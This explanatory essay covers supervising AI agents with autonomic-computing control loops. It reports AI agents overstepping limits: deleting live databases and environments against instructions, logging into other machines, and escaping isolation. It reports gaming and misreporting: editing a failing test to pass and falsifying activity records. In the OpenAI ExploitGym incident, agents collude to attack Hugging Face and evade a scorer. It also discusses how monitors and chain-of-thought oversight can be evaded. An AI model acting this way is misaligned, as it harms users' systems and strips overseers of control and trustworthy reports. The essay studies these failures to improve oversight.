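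The agent ran a destructive command against an explicit instruction. It could do this because it had write access to the live database and only the written instruction enforced the freeze. The system lacked the safeguard of a separate database for development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which people could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Newspapers widely repeated the agent's statement that it "panicked", but a language model produces such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

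The second case involves Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS service went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

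Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Amazon also said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. It denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI.

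The two accounts differ more on blame than on events. Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, but the agent still chose to do it, and an engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live environment to repair it. The missing safeguard was the second approval. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw the same problem.

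In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, described how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted the site's live systems, partly as a result of his own decisions. Grigorev was setting up a second site with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written record of them. The agent had advised keeping the two sites separate, but he rejected the advice to save money. While cleaning up duplicates, the agent loaded an old record that included the live site and chose to have Terraform remove everything it listed. The agent had permission to do so, and nothing protected the database from deletion. The automatic backups disappeared too, but AWS found a copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev then added protection against deletion and began running such commands himself.

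AWS's operations agent refuses to delete resources, and a similar refusal would probably have prevented the second and third accidents. It might not have prevented the first, because Replit's agent ran a command for updating a database's structure, which doesn't look like a deletion. Refusing all deletions also means that engineers have to do any legitimate clean-up themselves.

### Why there is no failure rate

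Wheatley writes that a quick search turns up dozens of stories about agents leaking data or deleting databases. These stories show that such failures can happen, and the better ones show how. One well-documented deletion can be enough reason for an engineer to change an agent's permissions.

Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often agents changed live systems without causing harm, and nobody has published that number. If agents made 10,000 such changes while these three deletions occurred, the rate would be about one in 3,300; if they made ten million, about one in 3.3 million. The three deletions are also only the ones that became public. Vendors publish their customers' successes, but a company has little reason to announce that its agent broke something for ten minutes, and it may not notice when an agent restores a service after a wrong diagnosis.

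People would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Amazon says Kiro caused no outage at AWS, while the *Financial Times* counted at least two outages involving AI tools. Palcuie's talk is also limited. He chose incidents that would teach his audience something, and his six or seven corrections all concern one kind of outage at one company, with models that Anthropic has since replaced.

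Companies that use these agents could count, from records they already have, how many proposals their staff rejected and how many approved changes they later had to reverse. AWS, for example, logs each approval and action under the name of the operator who approved it, and its agent keeps a journal of its steps that it cannot alter.

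## Supervising AI agents with ideas from autonomic computing, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent that repairs a website acts as the website's manager, but the agent also needs supervision because it can misread its task, use access the task doesn't require, or carry on when it should stop. Developers have therefore begun to treat the agent as a managed system and to build a second control loop around it.

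This second loop depends on what it can observe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. When a monitor detects something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or flag the problem for a person to review.

### An agent that edits the wrong files

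Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to correct its delivery charges. The task covers one folder of code, called "delivery". After the agent makes its correction, a test in the "payments" folder fails, so the agent edits the test until it passes. A supervising program could handle this in the stages of the MAPE-K loop:

| Stage | What the supervisor does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records every command and every changed file | The agent can alter the record |
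| Analysis | Compares the changed files with the folder named in the task | The agent does damage without leaving the folder |
| Planning | Chooses whether to allow the edit, ask an engineer, undo it or pause the agent | The response is too weak, or it interrupts legitimate work |
| Execution | Restores the test, withdraws write access to "payments" and pauses the agent | The agent has another route to the same files |
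| Shared knowledge | Holds the task, the permitted folders and earlier cases | Somebody listed the wrong folders |

The folder rule detects when the agent goes outside its task, but not how much that matters. Getting the delivery charge right may require a new payments test, in which case whoever wrote the task defined it too narrowly.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, grades real incidents on two scales (METR, 2026). Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. An agent that edits the payments test and mentions this in its summary has overreached a little. If it edits the test and reports that the original tests all passed, it has also deceived the engineer. The changed files are identical in both cases, so a supervisor that compares only files would treat them alike.

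OpenAI has tested a monitor on real cases of overreach. It replayed a small number of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that something it had been using was gone and began logging in to other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. In another, the model's commands kept hanging, so it ran one that forcibly ends every program it has permission to end. That would be more serious on a server that was also taking customers' orders. The replay used failures OpenAI already knew about, so it can't measure how many went unnoticed.

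The supervisor also has to keep up with the agent. If the supervisor reads the record every 10 minutes and the agent changes a file every 20 seconds, the agent can make 30 changes before the first check. In the shop's case, an engineer can easily undo them because nobody has released the code yet. An agent with access to the live payment system would need a check before each change.

### Moving control outside the model

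In IBM's original loop, the same manager plans a change and carries it out. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, argues that this is unsafe when the planner is a language model, because nobody can guarantee that a planner will respect a policy if it can also execute its own plans. Goujon is chief technology officer of IBM's consulting business in France. His AAM/5C model, short for Autonomic Architecture Model with five Capabilities, adds a validation step between planning and execution. For the payments test it would work like this:

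1. The language model proposes the edit but has no means of making it.
2. A rule engine compares the proposal with a signed policy and records a verdict. It applies fixed rules, so the same proposal in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict.
3. If the verdict is favourable, another component issues a token, a digital permit that covers this edit for a limited time. The agent can't issue or extend its own tokens.
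4. An enforcement point in front of the files checks the token, logs the edit and lets it through. It refuses any edit without a valid token.

The same rule covers groups of agents, so in Goujon's model an agreement between them is only another proposal. Kephart and Chess, by contrast, had expected autonomic elements to negotiate and then act on their agreements.

Goujon claims that one property follows from the design alone: every action an enforcement point admits carries a verified authorisation. This holds only if the enforcement point works correctly, nobody has stolen the keys that sign the permits, and every route to the files passes through an enforcement point. He lists whether agents can find a way around the enforcement points as a question for testing.

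A valid permit can still be a mistake because the rule engine relies on the information it receives, which Goujon acknowledges a compromised data source could distort. Also, the policy can forbid only what its writers can express as rules. "Do not edit files in payments" is easy to write as a fixed rule, but "do not weaken a test" requires someone to define weakening.

Most of the components already exist. Goujon points out that Open Policy Agent, a rule engine, can already allow or block each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, and that LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, can suspend an agent until a person approves a critical action. The idea of a small, tamper-proof check that every request must pass dates from 1972. Goujon's book adds a way to connect these parts and sets targets, such as authorising 95% of actions within half a second. He labels these as targets, and none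 of the book's figures comes from measuring the model.

AgentOps is the practice of running AI agents in service, named after DevOps, its equivalent for ordinary software. Engineers usually manage software by keeping numbered versions, monitoring the current one and returning to an earlier one when something breaks. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, argue that this approach fails for agents that keep learning after release, because their original instructions no longer explain their behaviour.

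In an invented example, a customer-support agent learns to offer refunds outside company policy. The proposed framework would regularly save what the agent has learned, so staff could replay its history and find where the habit came from. If the agent's behaviour seemed to be drifting, the platform would give a copy of it difficult refund cases in a test environment. The agent could also ask a supervisor for permission to handle an unusual case, and its limits would widen if it kept handling such cases well.

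In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose three nested loops that resemble MAPE-K. Agents act and adjust within seconds, revise their working instructions over days, and follow policies that change over weeks or months. People and agents read all of this in one shared set of text files. Each skill has a trust record that no language-model agent may edit, so an agent can improve its instructions for handling refunds but can't authorize itself to issue larger ones. Text from a customer's e-mail could end up in a shared file that agents trust, which Larsen and Moghaddam consider the most serious kind of prompt injection.

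Designed agent loops put the goal, the check and the stopping rule in a specification outside the agent. Macedo ranks five kinds of check, with a deterministic test first, then a fixed rule, a delayed result from real use, another model's opinion and a person's approval. Seventy per cent of the fifty specifications Macedo examined relied mainly on the top two kinds. Macedo also wants each loop to end in a named state, such as success, blocked or out of budget, so that a loop that gives up is never counted as having finished its task.

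But the shop's agent passed a check from the top of this ladder by editing the test. A deterministic check is reliable only if the agent can't change it. Macedo advises that whoever does the work should not also approve it, and this rule has to cover the files that define the check.

None of these four works reports an experiment. Goujon sets out ten hypotheses for others to test, Biswas and colleagues illustrate their framework with a scenario, and Larsen and Moghaddam outline a benchmark that could disprove their claims. Macedo counts what people wrote in a public library of loops, without running any of them. OpenAI's replay is better evidence that supervision can catch an overreaching agent, though OpenAI tested a different system.

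### Approving every action, or only the exceptions

Goujon places systems on a five-level scale, adapted from the one in the Sock Shop study. At level 0, people do everything by hand, and at level 1 they run scripts. At level 2, software suggests actions and a person decides. At level 3, the system makes reversible changes by itself, within limits that people set in advance, while a person supervises. At level 4, the system runs the whole operation and the rule engine authorises every action, while people approve only the policies.

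The reason for moving beyond level 2 is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, two of which are out of bounds. A person who spends 15 seconds approving each action needs

2,000 × 15 = 30,000 seconds

or more than eight hours. Now suppose a monitor flags 95% of the bad actions and 1% of the harmless ones, and the person sees only those. The monitor raises about 22 flags a day, of which roughly two are justified. At five minutes each, they take less than two hours. One bad action gets past the monitor about every ten days. The person who approves everything would have to catch more than 95% of the bad actions to do better, at a rate of four a minute all day. Bainbridge's account of people who watch quiet displays makes that hard to believe.

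This comparison assumes that the monitor holds a flagged action until a person has looked at it. If the monitor only reads the record afterwards, the action has already happened, so supervision by exception works best for reversible changes. Approving each action separately, on the other hand, can miss problems that are visible only in the sequence. For example, an agent may do something it shouldn't by reading a configuration file, installing a program and contacting a server, each of which is an ordinary step by itself.

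OpenAI combines the two. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that staff who use the company's coding agent, Codex, must normally turn on Auto-Review, a feature that identifies actions that look risky and sends them back to the user.

A human check was rarely the main one in Macedo's specifications, so people who write loops for agents seem willing to give up approving the work altogether. Starting a loop by hand was still the most common arrangement, so a person typically decides when the agent works, and software checks whether the work is good. But these are published examples, and people may watch their own agents more closely than their specifications require.

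Biswas and colleagues propose widening an agent's limits as its record improves, and Larsen and Moghaddam propose doing this separately for each skill. Separate records make sense, since a thousand correct refunds are little evidence that an agent should be allowed to close customers' accounts. But each record then contains fewer cases, so a clean record is weaker evidence about rare mistakes.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

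The best-documented failure of agent supervision began with experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July 2026, which launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI.

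Some of the agents were supposed to exploit a weakness that could not be exploited. One of these agents found that it could leave messages for others in a shared store from which they all installed software. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were communicating this way, and eventually about 1,200 did, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

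Kephart and Chess had wanted self-managing systems to detect and report impossible goals. These agents instead looked for ways to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, and that agents joined it even though they recognised it was outside their tasks.

Much of this effort went into defeating a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built. The agents quickly found a general way to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their activity records and reject answers obtained improperly. They spent days trying to get around this check, including by researching how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all of them small.

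Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which shares the report's title, adds that the false entries were easy to notice and that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents also tried to change records after the fact, but the investigators did not see them alter the originals. The attempts still matter for designing a supervisor, since a more capable agent might succeed.

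The agents also worked as a group. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. A large group also needs only one member to find a gap. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it independently, the chance that at least one of a thousand agents would do so is

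1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and a message board then makes the discovery available to everyone.

A validation step like Goujon's might have stopped part of this. A rule against contacting outside companies is easy to write, and an enforcement point on every route out of the test could have applied it. But the agents reached the internet through the same software store, which they were allowed to use, and leaving a message there took only the permissions they needed to install software. A rule engine that allowed installations would have approved those steps unless someone had foreseen this use.

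Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. According to 日本時事新聞, the store became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day, before the main message board existed. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI later said agents had been using such boards in training since May. In MAPE-K terms, the weakness was at least partly in response, not only in detection.

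OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 7 to 13 July, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards. They had so many long transcripts that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Supervisors of large groups of agents will usually face the same choice between reading very little of the record and relying on another model's analysis.

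### Isolation, monitoring and a 35-second halt

OpenAI tightened its controls after the incident and described them in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The document describes four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as its developers intend, limiting the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If one fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert somebody in time.

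OpenAI relies less on isolation as a model moves from research to general use. During training, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because, 日本時事新聞 reports, the company does not yet consider training in good behaviour sufficient to prevent harm. Training now runs without an internet connection, behind three layers of barriers, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. When employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Isolation then protects much less, so safety depends more on the model's behaviour and on the monitor.

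The builders of self-managing systems would have recognized most of this. They had learned to state the goal, limit what the managing software can change, check its results independently and keep a way to turn it off. The accidents with agents in live services especially support limiting what an agent can change, since a written instruction did not stop Replit's agent.

The isolation failed again, on a smaller scale, on 20 September. An agent training on search tasks found a gap in it and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

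OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop command in a program. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take seven more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 1,800 in two and a half hours. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide to stop the job. OpenAI has automated that decision for one kind of event, a model in training reaching the internet.

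If Control Room fails, the models' output stops. Google instead designed Borg to keep tasks running when its central controller is down, because customers depend on them. Stopping is the safer default for research, where the main loss is computing time. It is harder to justify when an agent is halfway through repairing the shop's database. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily end a program the agent has already started on another machine.

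### Where an agent differs from a server

The comparison with autonomic computing weakens because an agent can act on information about its own supervision. The shop's autoscaler has a target of 60%, and its formula contains nothing about what the target is for or who checks it. An agent reads its goal as text and has to interpret it. The ExploitGym agents treated a passing score as the goal, formed a theory of how the scorer worked, and acted on it.

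An agent can also recognise a test. The ExploitGym agents could identify the test they were taking and had read the paper that describes it. Google could try Autopilot on saved records before giving it control, because Autopilot calculates the same memory limit from the same readings in a trial and in service. But a language model may behave differently if it recognises a trial, so a good result there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in live use.

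Supervisors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. Unlike a disk drive reporting its readings, a model may be able to leave its real reasons out of this text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that would make this easier. It reports that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects its models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), by a team that tests models for the UK AI Security Institute before release, reports that many of the properties that monitoring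 depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

The supervisor is often a language model as well. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning. If the two models learned from similar data, the reviewer may accept the same bad argument that misled the agent. Similarly, in the example of the mistyped utility function, the manager judged its results by the same wrong figures that had caused its error.

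### Checks that fail for different reasons

A supervisor does not have to be perfect if others stand behind it. The usual reply to these objections is to combine several checks that work in different ways. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two monitoring models each miss 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of bad actions get past both. If the models are similar, and the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both. If the agent is also restricted in which files it can write to, and that restriction fails to cover 5% of bad actions for reasons unrelated to the monitors' mistakes, only 0.3% get past all three. The restriction helps because it applies however persuasively the agent explains its actions.

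The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, which is reasonable for broken disks but too optimistic for agents that look for gaps. An agent that knows about all three checks may search for an action that none of them covers. Checks that look separate can also share a weak point. In 2019, for example, one maintenance program could stop all of Google's redundant network controllers. OpenAI's practice of having its own models attack the barriers is a sensible way to find such weak points, though it will miss any that those models can't discover.

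Some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The Decoder describes a proposal by METR that AI companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly violate their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the causes of the most serious ones.

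Supervising AI agents again requires root-cause analysis, which had been mostly unnecessary in large cloud systems. Rebooting a computer often clears the fault, but a paused agent restarts with the same model and whatever tendency led it to exceed its limits.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.
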